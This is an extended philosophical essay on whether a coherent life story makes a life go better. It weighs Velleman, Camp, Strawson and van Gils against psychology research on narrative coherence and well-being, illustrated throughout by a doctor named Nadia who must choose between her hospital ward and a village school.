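In experiments published in 2001, the psychologists Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi asked people to judge lives with different endings. LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a study guide to Daniel Kahneman's book, describes the best-known one. Participants read about Jen, a fictional woman who never married and had no children. She was extremely happy all her life until a car crash killed her instantly and painlessly. Some participants read that she died at 30, and others that she died at 60. In another version she lived five years longer, to 35 or 65, and the extra years were pleasant but less happy than before. The participants judged how much total happiness Jen had experienced.

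The participants' ratings did not follow the total happiness in Jen's life. Suppose, for illustration, that each of her very happy years is worth 9 and each of the five milder extra years is worth 6. Her total would be 270 if she died at 30, 540 if she died at 60, and 300 if she died at 35 after the extra years. The participants rated her life about the same whether she died at 30 or 60, and substantially lower when she had the five extra years. Their ratings look more like an average with extra weight on the end. In this example, adding the milder years lowers the average from 9 to about 8.6.

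Kahneman found the same pattern in judgements of much shorter experiences. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, describe an experiment in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The milder ending made the longer trial seem less bad in memory, and this led people to choose it when asked which trial to repeat, even though it involved more pain. Kahneman and Riis explain such choices by the peak/end rule, under which people judge an episode by how it felt at the end, or by an average of the end and the most intense moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

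Kahneman and Riis would not trust memory here. They describe a music lover who enjoys a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a horrible noise. He says the noise ruined the experience, but they point out that it ruined only his memory of it, since he had already enjoyed half an hour of music. Trout's *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence* sets this research beside Velleman's argument, and its title suggests that narrative coherence can be an illusion. Perhaps people prefer the rising life for the same reason they prefer the longer trial in cold water.

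This is a serious problem for the bare preference for an upward slope. Nobody thinks that 30 seconds of slightly warmer water redeems the minute before it, so people evidently favour improving sequences even when there is no story to appreciate. The experiments are less of a problem for Velleman's other examples. The lottery winner and the elected politician have equally good endings, and the peak/end rule gives no reason to rank one above the other. Moreover, the participants were judging Jen's total happiness, and adding up the years is the right way to do that. Velleman is asking how good a life is, and he denies that the answer is a total.

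Ordinary people seem to care about how the events of a life connect as well as how it ends. *What makes a life meaningful?* reports that people's judgements of how meaningful a life was depended on the order of its elements and how well they formed a coherent whole, not only on what it contained. That supports Velleman's description of what people think, but it cannot show that they are right, and a meaningful life may not be the same as a life that is good for the person who lives it.

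Nadia's summers at the school end with the children waving her off, and she remembers that all winter. Kahneman and Riis mention a study of holidays by Wirtz and colleagues in which people's remembered enjoyment, rather than their enjoyment at the time, predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip. If Nadia kept a diary through July, including the afternoons when nobody listened, she would have better evidence about teaching than her memory of the last day.

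### Living towards an unknown ending

Velleman's reader looks back over two complete lives, and Jen is dead, but Nadia has to decide what to do while her life is still going on. Extending her earlier work on Wordsworth's *Prelude*, Elisabeth Camp (2024) argues in *Stories and Selves* that a life story is a poor guide to action because we have to decide in the middle of our lives.

Camp accepts that stories are useful in two ways. They let people grasp a series of past events as a whole, which Louis Mink compared to seeing a river from the air instead of drifting down it. They also give people templates for thinking about the future. The psychologist Jerome Bruner thought of stories as conventional ways of dealing with plans that have gone wrong, so a person in trouble can recognise the kind of trouble she is in and what people usually do next.

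A story can do the first job because its ending determines which earlier events belong in it, how the teller should describe them and what they contributed. Camp calls this retrospective necessity. Nadia's boredom at 18 belongs in the homecoming story because that story ends with her return. In the story that ends on the ward, the teller could leave the boredom out or describe it as ambition.

Camp then considers the view, suggested by MacIntyre's idea of a quest and Schechtman's 1996 theory, that a person's self is the main character in the story of her whole life. On this view, the meaning of each event depends on how the life ends, so who Nadia is now depends on something that has not happened, and she can only guess at it. If she ought to do whatever best continues the story, she can only guess at that too. Camp quotes the critic Peter Brooks, who wrote that all narrative may be "in essence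 obituary".

Camp thinks that a reader halfway through a novel is better placed than a person halfway through life, though neither knows the ending. The reader trusts that the author has arranged the events to lead somewhere, so if a letter goes missing in chapter two, it probably matters. Someone who believes that God has planned her life can read it in the same way. For anyone else, the vacancy at the village school may or may not be a turning point.

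A life story can still guide a person's choices if she assumes an ending. In Camp's example, a woman who meets a stranger by chance sees him as her future husband if she takes her life to be a romantic comedy, or as the mistake that will ruin her if she takes it to be a tragedy. But an assumed ending picks out one path and hides the others, so the next step can feel inevitable. If events do not fit the story, she may feel that only one way of reaching the right ending remains, or, if that ending becomes impossible, that she is a failure. Camp recalls the boxer in *On the Waterfront* who laments that he could have been a contender. Camp thinks the danger is greatest after a trauma such as rape or war, because the event is so important that the rest of the victim's life may seem to be about it, often in a story in which she blames herself.

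### Would a provisional ending do?

The obvious reply is that people often act on guesses. A doctor who is unsure what is wrong with a patient makes a provisional diagnosis, starts treatment and revises the diagnosis if the patient does not improve. Nadia could likewise suppose that her story ends in the village, live accordingly and revise the story if she turns out to be wrong.

This is a good reply to part of Camp's argument. She seems to underestimate how much an unfinished story can mean. On Rosati's definition, an event gets its meaning from later events, which need not include the last one. Five more summers have already shown that the first was more than a favour to the head teacher. Nadia's death at 85 may change the first summer's significance again, but it already has some. Nadia also doesn't need an author to limit the possible interpretations, because what she has done and promised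 already limits them.

The comparison with a diagnosis fails, however, when Nadia has to choose which ending to assume. A wrong diagnosis usually becomes apparent because the patient gets worse, but an assumed ending, like the announcements of Velleman's robot, tends to come true. Five years of teaching would make the homecoming look right, and five more years of promotions and grateful patients would do the same for the ward. Camp warns that an assumed life story can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, so living by one would be a poor test of it.

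Making the ending less definite doesn't solve Nadia's problem either, because, as Camp points out, it then gives her less guidance about what to do. If she firmly assumes that she will end up in the village, she knows to resign in spring, but she may not notice an opening to train junior doctors that would suit her better. If she assumes only that she will probably do something useful somewhere, she will notice the opening but have no particular reason to take it.

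Provisional endings work best when they are close. Kauppinen thinks a life is a chain of chapters rather than one plot with a beginning, middle and end, and that each chapter can build on earlier ones or change what they meant. Nadia could treat a single winter at the school as a chapter that ends at Easter, and she would find out how it had gone while she could still act on the answer. This reply succeeds, but only by giving up much of what a life story was meant to provide. Nadia can use a chapter to decide what to do until Easter, but the story that was supposed to make the doctor and the teacher parts of one life had to cover her whole life.

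### Labels, metaphors, details and games

Camp thinks people turn to life stories because they assume nothing else can give their lives meaning or guide what they do. She calls a story one kind of frame, a device that focuses people's thinking so that they notice some things before others, explain them in a certain way and are ready to respond. Frames keep people from being overwhelmed by detail and help them stick to their principles when tempted, but every frame leads its users to overlook whatever does not fit. Camp suggests four other kinds of frame that may help people make sense of themselves.

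| Frame | One of Camp's examples | What it offers | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity label | "Mom" or "doctor" | An open-ended script for being that kind of person | Reducing her to the label, or bringing in assumptions that are false of her |
| Metaphor | "I am a snowplow" | A fresh view that nobody mistakes for the whole truth | Few clear instructions |
| Telling detail | A woman who rolls the socks and underwear in her drawers | A vivid, particular sign of a wider pattern | No indication of how to extend the pattern to new situations |
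| Game | A role with goals and rules | Practice in acting and paying attention in a certain way | Cutting the player off from the confusion of real life |

None of the four depends on how a life ends. Camp is already a philosophy professor and a mother, and nothing that happens when she is 80 can make that false. Frames also affect conduct more directly than a life story does, because a woman who thinks of herself as a teacher will notice today that the boy by the window has stopped talking to his friends.

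Nadia could begin with the labels "doctor" and "teacher". Both are true of her now, and they don't contradict each other. The conflict arises when she adds an ending to either, as the doctor who never leaves or the teacher who went home. Without the endings, she might find that being a doctor requires less of her than she supposed. But Camp notes that some labels, including "doctor", name an achievement and so bring a story with them. Nadia's colleagues may use the label to mean someone who would never take a winter off, and if she accepts that meaning, she will bring back the ending she had removed. A more exact label that she chooses herself, such as "a doctor who teaches", is safer, though it doesn't settle how many months of the year she should spend doing each.

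A game would give her something to do. Following the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, Camp describes games as ways of taking on a temporary role, with its own goals, skills and habits of attention. Nadia could take unpaid leave and adopt the role of village teacher for one winter under strict rules. She would teach every school day until Easter, not ring the ward, and decide nothing about the future before the end of term. The rules would make her act as a teacher on days when she least feels like one, which her six summers have never done. Her summers already have some of the faults of a game, since the weather is good, she knows when she will leave, and someone else deals with the children who fall behind in November.

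The winter would have its own risks. The children might lose another teacher at Easter, and Nadia's colleagues would have to cover her shifts. Camp also warns that people who try on a frame as an experiment can end up captured by it. By April, Nadia might prefer the school only because she had grown used to it, although she has also had fifteen years to grow used to the ward.

Camp recommends trying several frames in a playful spirit, though she does not consider the matter trivial. She cites a reading of Primo Levi's *The Periodic Table* in which Levi uses the label "chemist" to recover a self that the story of the Holocaust threatened to take over. But she acknowledges that playfulness makes people vulnerable and can be unwise around those who are hostile to them. Someone who keeps switching frames may also never live fully by any of them. And many people do well with a single label or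 story from their culture and have no need to experiment.

Camp suggests that for people whom no frame fits, making a self can be more like sculpting than storytelling. A sculptor starts with a particular block of stone and works on it bit by bit. Camp takes from Nietzsche the idea that a person can give her character a style through long practice, so that one taste shows in everything she does. This unity would be present throughout a life and would not have to wait for its ending. Nadia may already have some of it. She explains frightening things plainly, both to a man before his operation and to a child who has heard that the river is rising, and anyone who watched her do both would recognize the same character.

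## What studies show about life stories and well-being

Psychologists seldom get to follow someone like Nadia from the ward to the classroom, so they usually ask people for their life stories. Since the 1980s they have scored these stories for features such as coherence and emotional tone, and compared the scores with how contented or depressed the tellers are. The results bear on a factual dispute among the philosophers. Schechtman's defenders think a coherent story helps people live well, while Strawson thinks many people live well without one. Nadia might also learn from the results whether she would be happier with the more coherent of her two stories.

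### From an interview to a number

Much of this research uses an interview that the psychologist Dan McAdams developed. In *The Episodic Man*, McAdams (2021) describes it as a two-hour session in which people recount important events and say what they expect of the future. The interviewer asks for particular scenes, which Goffredi and Sheldon (2024) list as high points, low points, turning points, childhood memories, challenges and major transitions. Nadia might choose the night she lost her first patient as a low point and the summer of 2021 as a turning point.

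Trained readers, called coders, then score the transcript. Goffredi and Sheldon sort what coders look for into four groups, following a 2016 review by Jonathan Adler and colleagues. Structural elements concern how coherent the story is. Motivational themes concern what the teller wants, such as achievement or closeness to other people. Affective themes concern the story's emotional course, for example whether bad events lead to good ones. Themes of integrative meaning making concern what the teller concludes about herself from events.

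Coherence belongs to the first group, and researchers long measured it in different ways. Reese, Haden and colleagues (2011), in *Coherence of Personal Narratives across the Lifespan*, proposed that a story is coherent if a listener who knows nothing about the event beforehand can tell what happened, when and where, and what it meant to the teller. Coders give the story up to three points on each of three dimensions.

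| Score | Context | Chronology | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither time nor place | Little or no sign of the order of events | Off the topic, or no apparent point |
| 1 | Time or place, but not both | A listener could put fewer than half of the actions in order | A clear topic that the teller does not develop |
| 2 | Both, but one is vague | A listener could order between half and three-quarters of them | A topic developed with causes, explanations and evaluations |
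| 3 | Both are specific | A listener could order more than three-quarters of them | The same, with a resolution or a link to the teller's identity or other experiences |

Later researchers often add the three scores for a total out of nine, as in *An Investigation of the Coherence of Oral Narratives*. Here is how Nadia might describe her first summer at the school.

> In June 2021 the head of our village school rang me because a teacher had just left. I took the class until the end of August. In the third week I noticed that I had stopped thinking about the ward, because the children needed all my attention. I have gone back every summer since, and I know now that I am a teacher as well as a doctor.

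She would probably score nine out of nine, since she gives the time, place and order of events, explains them, and ends with a conclusion about herself. An account of the winter night when she decided she belonged on the ward could score just as high.

Coders agree well about these scores. When Reese and her five co-authors separately scored the same 15 transcripts, their agreement averaged between 0.80 and 0.89 on the three dimensions, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then applied the scheme to 498 stories by people aged from three to middle age.

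But the scheme measures only part of what philosophers mean by a coherent life story. It covers single events, so it cannot show whether Nadia's career and her summers make sense together. An older scheme Dana Baerger and McAdams published in 1999 comes closer, because one of its four scales rates how well an event's meaning fits the teller's history and identity. Coders also do not check whether a story is true. They judge the order of events only from the teller's words, so if Nadia invented the phone call, her score would not change.

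The scales may also partly measure local custom. *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey* (2018) compares the life stories of educated young people in Turkey and Germany, using seven-point scales for how clearly a story orders events in time, explains how the teller developed, and connects its themes. The Turkish stories scored lower. The scales may give higher scores to a way of talking about oneself that is more common in Germany, which seems at least as likely as young people in Turkey understanding their lives less well.

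### Coherent stories and contented people

Waters and Fivush (2015), in *Relations Between Narrative Coherence, Identity, and Psychological Well-Being in Emerging Adulthood*, had 103 undergraduates write about two significant events in their lives and two kinds of recurring event. They scored the accounts for coherence and gave the students questionnaires about their well-being. Students who wrote more coherently about single events tended to report greater well-being. The dissertation *Functions of Autobiographical Memory in Single and Recurring Events*, which analyses stories from 103 undergraduates in the same way, gives correlations between this kind of coherence and good relationships (0.35), a sense of purpose (0.22) and a positive view of oneself (0.19). The last is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Even the largest means that coherence accounts for only about 12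 per cent of the variation in how students rated their relationships.

Waters and Fivush found no such link for the stories about recurring events. This limits what Nadia can learn from the study, since her work at the school is by now a recurring event. The students were also about 19 on average, and had much less life experience to make sense of than she does.

Other research is mixed. Vanden Poel and Hermans (2019), in *Narrative Coherence and Identity*, studied 395 Americans aged 18 to 30 and found that those with more coherent stories had a healthier sense of identity. McAdams reports that people with borderline personality disorder, which often involves an unstable sense of self, tell less coherent stories than comparable people without it. But Fivush and colleagues found no significant link between coherence and well-being in a 2003 study.

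Even a reliable correlation would not show that coherence makes people happier. Depression might make it harder to tell an orderly story, or something else, such as a secure childhood, might lead to both coherence and happiness. The dissertation argues that coherence improves well-being, citing evidence that people who use more words like "because" and "before" when writing about emotional events report better health months later. But someone who is already recovering may find it easier to explain what happened.

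Studies that follow people over time are more helpful, because later depression cannot have caused the coherence of the life stories people told earlier. In a group of 111 adolescents, those who explained more clearly at about 16 how one event led to another had fewer symptoms of depression five years later. *Perceived Autobiographical Coherence Predicts Depressive Symptoms Over Time Through Positive Self–Concept* (2021) reports a similar pattern for people's own sense that their past is coherent, and suggests that this sense helps by making them think better of themselves. However, whatever made these people coherent may also have protected them from depression.

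Experiments support one explanation, that coherent people are easier to like. For *I like you better when you are coherent*, Vanaken and colleagues (2020) wrote coherent and incoherent versions of stories about events such as a graduation or a grandparent's death, and 96 adults judged the coherent narrators more favourably. A follow-up, *Be coherent and become heard*, used 128 stories that differed systematically on the three dimensions of the Reese scheme. This preference for coherent narrators may be why coherence correlated most strongly with good relationships in the dissertation. If so, the benefit depends on other people being able to follow the story, and they could follow either of Nadia's stories.

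The correlations all come from comparing different people, whereas Nadia has to compare two stories of her own. People who tell coherent stories may be happier because they think clearly, or because their parents talked with them about the past, and Nadia would have those advantages whichever story she told. Some evidence suggests that coherence is partly a habit of the teller. Researchers scored the coherence of what 224 undergraduates wrote about the best and worst events of their lives, and of the life stories that 98 adults told twice, four years apart. People were consistent in how coherently they told their stories, although the event and the occasion also made a difference. A correlation between people's usual style and their happiness gives Nadia no reason to prefer one story over the other.

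In *The empirical structure of narrative identity*, McLean, Syed and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,565 stories from 855 people and found that the many features psychologists score fall into three groups: motivational and emotional themes, how people reason about their past, and structure, which includes coherence. The motivational and emotional themes were most reliably related to well-being. So someone who tells a coherent story in which everything gets worse is probably doing less well than someone who tells a muddled story about getting through a bad year with her friends.

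Contented people may simply describe their lives more cheerfully. The Adler review partly answers this objection. According to McAdams, it found that certain themes in people's stories predict their well-being even after researchers control for personality traits such as extraversion and neuroticism. But controlling for traits does not remove the effect of a good or bad year. If Nadia told her homecoming story more warmly, it might mean that teaching suits her, or only that she was interviewed in July, during the school holidays.

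### Rewriting a life as a hero's journey

To learn whether a story does people good, researchers have to change the story and see what happens. Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life*, did this with a plot that the writer Joseph Campbell found in myths around the world. They reduced the plot to seven elements: a protagonist, a change of circumstances, a quest, allies, a challenge, a transformation, and a legacy.

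Rogers and colleagues began by giving 592 Americans one questionnaire on how far their lives resembled a hero's journey and another on how meaningful their lives felt. The two scores were strongly correlated, at 0.74. But the questionnaires overlap. One contains the statement "My life has a clear objective", and the other asks about having life goals. After the researchers allowed for nine related measures, such as grit and a clear sense of self, the figure fell to 0.42.

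In a second study, 414 people recorded their life stories and coders rated how closely each one resembled a hero's journey. These ratings also predicted how meaningful the tellers found their lives, but much more weakly, with a correlation that works out to about 0.17. The difference suggests that much of the first result came from asking the same people similar questions twice.

In one of the experiments that followed, 381 people either answered writing prompts that led them through the seven elements in order or described ordinary things, such as objects in their homes. The first group's prompts ended by asking them to describe how they might see themselves as a hero on an epic journey. Afterwards, they rated their lives as more meaningful, at 5.14 on average against 4.83 for the second group, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the first group would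 report more meaning than one from the second about 56 times in 100. The first group's ratings of flourishing, which includes having good relationships and being optimistic, were higher by a similar amount.

Because Rogers and colleagues assigned people to the two tasks at random, the gain can be attributed to the retelling. But participants answered the questions right after writing, so the study does not show whether the gain would last even a few days.

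It also doesn't show that coherence was responsible. In a further experiment with 449 people, Rogers and colleagues compared the full exercise with two partial versions. In one, people answered the questions about the seven elements in random order, believing the questions were unrelated. In the other, people wrote eight separate episodes in which they were an epic hero, and were told the episodes need not be related.

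| What people wrote | Average rating of meaning in life |
|---|---|
| The full hero's journey | 5.73 |
| Unconnected heroic episodes | 5.49 |
| The seven elements in random order | 5.46 |
| Ordinary objects and activities | 5.20 |

The full version did significantly better than the ordinary descriptions, but not significantly better than either partial version. Rogers and colleagues conclude that people benefit both from thinking about the elements and from fitting them into a heroic frame. The results support that conclusion but do not isolate the benefit of joining events into one story. People who wrote about disconnected moments of heroism gained about half as much as those who wrote the whole journey, perhaps because people feel better after remembering a time when they were brave.

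Another experiment suggests a drawback. After the writing task, 275 people studied strings of letters that followed a hidden rule, then picked out which of 30 new strings followed it too. Those who had retold their lives as a hero's journey picked more strings, 12.3 on average against 11.1, but were no more accurate. The exercise seems to have made them more likely to see patterns, whether or not they were there. Rogers and colleagues reply that events in real life seldom have a true meaning that people could get wrong, and that seeing meaning in them helps people cope. In their last experiment, people who did the exercise said they were coping better with their most important personal problem.

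That reply is reasonable for someone trying to live with an unexplained illness. It is less convincing for Nadia, because she wants to know whether the vacancy of 2021 showed her something about her work or merely came when she was tired. After the exercise she might feel sure that it began her quest. But she could also write the ward story as a hero's journey, with the city as the change of circumstances, her senior colleagues as allies and the patients she saved as a legacy, and her life would probably feel more meaningful after that too.

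A newer study has the same limitation. In *The House with a Million Windows*, Kommers, Immel and colleagues (2026) had 40 people retell a personal story after reading variations written by a language model. Participants reported a stronger narrative identity afterwards, but this does not show that they had found out which story was right.

### Doing without a story

Most people seem to enjoy telling their life stories. McAdams describes a study he carried out with Ariana Turner and others, in which more than 150 adults in midlife rated their mood before and after his interview. Their mood improved on average, though for fewer than one in ten it stayed the same or got slightly worse. The researchers compared the ten clearest of these cases with the ten people whose mood improved most. People in the first group rarely drew conclusions about themselves from what had happened to them. When the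 interviewer asked what an event meant for their life as a whole, they often became frustrated, and some said it meant nothing.

These people sound like Strawson's Episodics, although the interview did not test whether they felt that their present selves had been there in the past. Their existence counts against the psychological Narrativity thesis. The study is much weaker evidence about whether they live well, because the researchers measured how much they enjoyed an interview. Someone can dislike being asked what her divorce meant and still have got over it.

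McAdams now thinks that some people may have no narrative identity at all, a possibility he says researchers have mostly ignored. He came to this view while writing a psychological biography of Donald Trump, who in his opinion fights each battle as it comes and never joins them into a story. The biography is an unflattering judgement of one man, based on public records and other people's interviews. McAdams also calls Trump highly narcissistic, so nobody could tell which of the faults he describes come from lacking a story. He leaves open whether an episodic outlook has benefits or drawbacks for people in general.

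People with unusual memories offer another test. In 2015 Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and colleagues described three healthy adults who knew facts about their lives but had never been able to relive events from their past. Recordings of their brain activity lacked the signs that normally accompany vivid recollection. Their other mental abilities were normal, and they were managing their lives well. The researchers called the condition severely deficient autobiographical memory.

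These three people show that an adult can function well without mentally revisiting her past, which supports Strawson. But their lives differ from the one he describes, because he vividly remembers his fall from the boat. Someone with deficient memory might know that she once fell from a boat, be unable to picture it, and still regard it as the day she became careful. Her life story would then consist of facts instead of scenes. And because the researchers were describing healthy people, three cases cannot show how often the condition does harm.

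Amnesia caused by brain damage is more severe. After a motorcycle accident, a Canadian known as K.C. could not remember any event from his life or imagine any in his future. Donna Kwan, Carl Craver and colleagues asked him to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Like healthy people, he valued the later sum less the longer he had to wait, and the decline was orderly. In later work with other amnesic patients, Craver and colleagues argued that such people are not stuck in the present, since they understand time and can take the future into account.

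This is a problem for the view that a person has to project herself into a story to care about her future. K.C. could judge a larger sum worth waiting for without picturing himself spending it. But these experiments involved only dates and amounts of money. To choose between the ward and the school, Nadia needs to know what each life would be like and what she would miss. Nobody has shown that a person could make that choice well with no access to her past.

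### What telling does to the teller

Strawson's worry about retelling is justified if storytelling shifts memory in one direction. Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh found in 2000 that it can. Their participants read a story, wrote a slanted letter about one of its characters, and later tried to recall the original. Their mistakes tended to match the slant of their letters. This happened even when the letters contained few specific details, so the slant itself seemed to reorganise what people remembered.

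The participants were recalling a fictional character's life, and people may be more careful when recalling their own. Still, Nadia has a reason to slant her account when she tells her mother why she comes home each June, and a different reason when she tells her colleagues why she always returns. If she has told her mother more often than her colleagues, she may remember the summers as happier than they were.

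Giving reasons can affect what people want as well as what they remember. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed people the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. People missed most switches and readily explained choices they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

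Thomas Strandberg and colleagues used the same trick with political opinions in 2018. In their first experiment, 140 people answered questions about current issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. The participants corrected only about half of the changes. Some only confirmed the altered answers, while others also gave arguments for them. A week later, both groups' views on the same issues had shifted towards the false answers, considerably more among those who had argued for them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results, and people who were more involved in politics were no better at noticing the changes.

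Velleman's theory predicts something like this, since it says that people try to act in keeping with what they have said about themselves. The results also mean that asking Nadia to explain herself can change what she wants. If a friend asks, "Why do you love teaching so much?", she will look for reasons and may come away loving it slightly more. She has worked at both places for years, though, and no sleight of hand could convince her that she had never wanted to be a doctor. She might well be persuaded, however, about which of the two jobs she would rather do this winter, which is what the hospital has asked her.

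### What torn people do

Conflicts like Nadia's are common. Jones and Hynie (2017), in *Similarly Torn, Differentially Shorn*, showed 116 Canadian psychology students a list of pairs of identities, such as student and employee or family member and friend, and asked which pair had troubled them most. Eighty-nine, or 77 per cent, reported a conflict. On a scale from 1 to 7, these students rated both the stress of the conflict and how much they had learned and grown from it at about 5.

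Drawing on earlier theories, Jones and Hynie measured four ways of dealing with such a conflict. In reconciliation, a person tries to integrate the two identities, as Nadia would by running a clinic at the school. In realignment, she chooses one over the other. In retreat, she avoids both, perhaps by taking an office job in a third town. In reflection, she lets the situation decide, as Nadia has more or less done for six years by being a doctor until June and a teacher until September. People can combine these strategies, and Jones and Hynie do not treat them as types of person.

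In two further studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to describe a conflict between roles, between relationships, or between ethnicity and nationality. People with conflicting roles relied more on choosing one in one study, and people with conflicting relationships relied more on retreat in the other, but neither pattern appeared in both. More interestingly for Nadia, how much people used realignment and retreat correlated with how flexible they thought their identities were, not with how important they thought them. If that holds generally, we should not conclude that someone who gave up one identity cared about it less. She may have given it up because it was more flexible.

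Researchers who study migrants have more evidence about which strategy works best. According to Jones and Hynie, the psychologist John Berry found that people who keep their old culture while adopting the new one adapt best, those who feel part of neither adapt worst, and those who choose one over the other fall in between. This seems to favour reconciliation, but Berry also found that people who combine both cultures tend to have more social support and more flexible personalities, either of which might help them whatever their strategy. Migrants can also often speak one language at home and another at work, whereas Nadia cannot be in the village and the city at the same time.

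How much conflict a person feels can also change quickly. Jones and Hynie describe research on people with two cultures, who saw their cultures as more compatible after recalling good experiences of belonging to both, and as less compatible after recalling bad ones. If Nadia writes to the hospital after remembering the patient who asked for her by name in the village shop, she may feel that being a doctor and being a teacher fit together quite well. If she writes after a phone call about a colleague who had to cover her shifts all summer, she may feel that they never will.

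## Using coherence to choose between two ideals

The hospital wants Nadia's answer by spring, and a friend offers to work it out from her life story. He will write the best continuation of her life in which she lives up to the ideal of the doctor, and the best one in which she lives up to the ideal of the teacher. He will then score both for coherence, and he thinks Nadia should live whichever scores higher.

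Few defenders of life stories would state the rule so bluntly, but van Gils finds something close to it in several of them. MacIntyre thought that a person who asks what is good for her is asking how to complete the unity of her life. Velleman once wrote that if a more intelligible story is open to someone, she has a better rationale for acting it out instead. He has also acknowledged that an ideal can move a person to do the less intelligible thing, so he would probably accept the rule only with exceptions.

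### Scoring two futures

The friend writes these two continuations:

> Nadia stays. The hospital makes her head of the ward because she has done every job on it, and the young doctors she trains stay on because she did. At 50 she gives up her summers at the school. At 65 she retires from the ward she joined at 26.

> Nadia resigns in spring. She teaches until the children of her first pupils are in her class. When the river floods again, she knows which families to ring. She grows old in the village she had once been eager to leave.

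He rates each life from 0 to 3 on order, causal explanation and theme, which here includes how well the ending resolves what the beginning set up. The ratings are invented, but he can give reasons for them. Both lives are easy to put in order. In the doctor's life each promotion follows from earlier work, but the summers at the school fit the theme badly. The teacher's life has a strong theme but depends on the school happening to lose a teacher in 2021.

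| | Order | Causal explanation | Theme | Total with equal weights | Total with causal explanation doubled | Total with theme doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Teacher | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

If the friend simply adds the ratings, the lives tie. If he counts causal explanation twice, the doctor wins by a point, and if he counts theme twice, the teacher does. More generally, if the weights for order, causal explanation and theme are *a*, *b* and *c*, the doctor's total is 3*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* and the teacher's is 3*a* + 2*b* + 3*c*, so the doctor leads by *b* − *c*. Both lives have the same rating for order, so the result depends only on whether causal explanation gets more weight than theme.

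Nadia's choice between the ward and the school now depends on what makes a good narrative. Carroll, who thinks a narrative needs causes, would have a reason to give double weight to causal explanation. Velleman, who thinks a narrative's ending should resolve the feelings aroused at the start, would have a reason to give double weight to theme. It would be strange if Nadia ought to resign because Velleman has the better theory of narrative.

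The friend could ask Nadia to choose the weights herself. While he added up the totals, she would probably notice which result she was hoping for. That would be worth knowing, but she could have learned the same thing by tossing a coin and noticing which side she wanted to land face up.

The ratings are no more certain than the weights. A second rater could break the tie by giving the doctor's life 3 for theme, and even trained coders do not agree perfectly about events that have already happened. The friend also has to decide what the "best" continuation is. If it is the best life for Nadia, he needs to know what would be good for her before he scores anything. If it is the most coherent story he can write, the result depends partly on whether he writes better about hospitals or schools.

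### Which identity should give way

Van Gils objects that a person can usually satisfy the Unification Ideal in more than one way, as Juliet could by putting either Romeo or the Capulets first. The friend can reply that unity comes in degrees, and that by his rule Juliet should choose whichever life would be more unified. This helps only if one life is clearly more unified, and if that is a good reason to choose it.

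Korsgaard makes unity central to being a person. As Justin White (2023) explains in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, she thinks that people have many practical identities and have to unite them into a coherent whole. She admits that they also need a way of balancing aims they cannot combine. According to van Gils, she calls this the "missing principle" and says little about it, except that it must unify a person's agency.

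Van Gils looks for something more definite in Korsgaard's work and finds two possibilities. Korsgaard believes that human beings create value, so she could say that a torn person must choose without any further ground. Van Gils doubts that people settle life-defining conflicts this way, because someone who is torn usually wants a ground for her decision.

The other possibility is to follow whichever identity goes deeper. Korsgaard thinks that losing a deep identity can feel like death or worse. But people do not control how deep an identity goes, and they may discover its depth only when they try to give it up. Van Gils borrows an example from the philosopher Rachel Cohon about people who want to become US citizens but cannot bring themselves to renounce their old citizenship. Nadia might learn something similar if she tried to write her resignation and could not finish it.

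Depth shows how much a person would lose by changing, but not that the change would be a mistake. Van Gils also mentions someone who has decided on a divorce and finds that she cannot go through with it. Her marriage may go very deep and still be bad for her. And Nadia might find that she could write neither a resignation to the hospital nor a farewell to the school.

### Fifteen years against six summers

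A story about someone's future is easier to connect with a long past than with a short one. Nadia's six summers at the school add up to only about eighteen months. A story that continues her life as a doctor has many more events to build on, so the friend's method tends to favour the older commitment.

Van Gils's other example shows how odd this can be. Romeo has belonged to the Montague family all his life, and he has loved Juliet since last night's party. If he went by what best continued his life so far, he would go home and forget her. Shakespeare made a much better story out of the other choice, but that choice killed them both, which is a reason to doubt that the best story makes the best life.

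Van Gils argues more generally that the demand for a unified life story makes radical change look irrational. If the rationality of a choice depends on how well it continues someone's story, then a choice is less rational the further it departs from that story. But some departures are plainly sensible, so the demand cannot be right as it stands. Van Gils accepts that narrative theorists leave room for ordinary change, since Velleman says that a story may have several possible next turns, but his objection concerns changes in what a person values.

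In one of his examples, a doctoral student works twelve-hour days in a laboratory and takes medicine for a cold that never goes away. One day she thinks she is ruining herself, and she begins to consider an administrative job at the university. Her story so far is about curiosity and ambition, so an academic career would continue it best, but she has come to doubt both of those values. The philosopher Peter Goldie made the same point about midlife crises, in which a person cannot use her story to weigh her options because she no longer trusts the values that shaped it.

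Walker's religious convert seems to offer a reply, since he changes radically and can still explain how his old life led to his new one. This works for someone looking back, and Van Gils himself thinks stories are very good at making sense of the past. But the friend has to score Nadia's new life before she has lived it, when the explanation for the change may not exist yet. If he made one up, he would be scoring his own invention.

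People can also make sense of a choice without referring to their life story. Van Gils imagines a private school teacher who visits a poor neighbourhood, meets orphaned children, and decides to adopt one. A friend points out how many of her plans she would have to give up. The teacher is offended and answers that this isn't about her. Her concern for the child fully explains the decision, even though nothing in her comfortable life led up to it. Van Gils concludes that it is arbitrary to give a commitment more weight because it grew out of a person's life story.

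He is right about the extra weight, though the past does give Nadia reasons. Her years on the ward have given her skills, colleagues who rely on her, and good evidence of how she copes with a bad night. She can count these directly, and if she also counted the length of the story they belong to, she would be counting some of them twice. If she had instead taught for fifteen years and spent six summers on a ward, the same method would tend to favour the school, although neither kind of work would be any more or less worthwhile.

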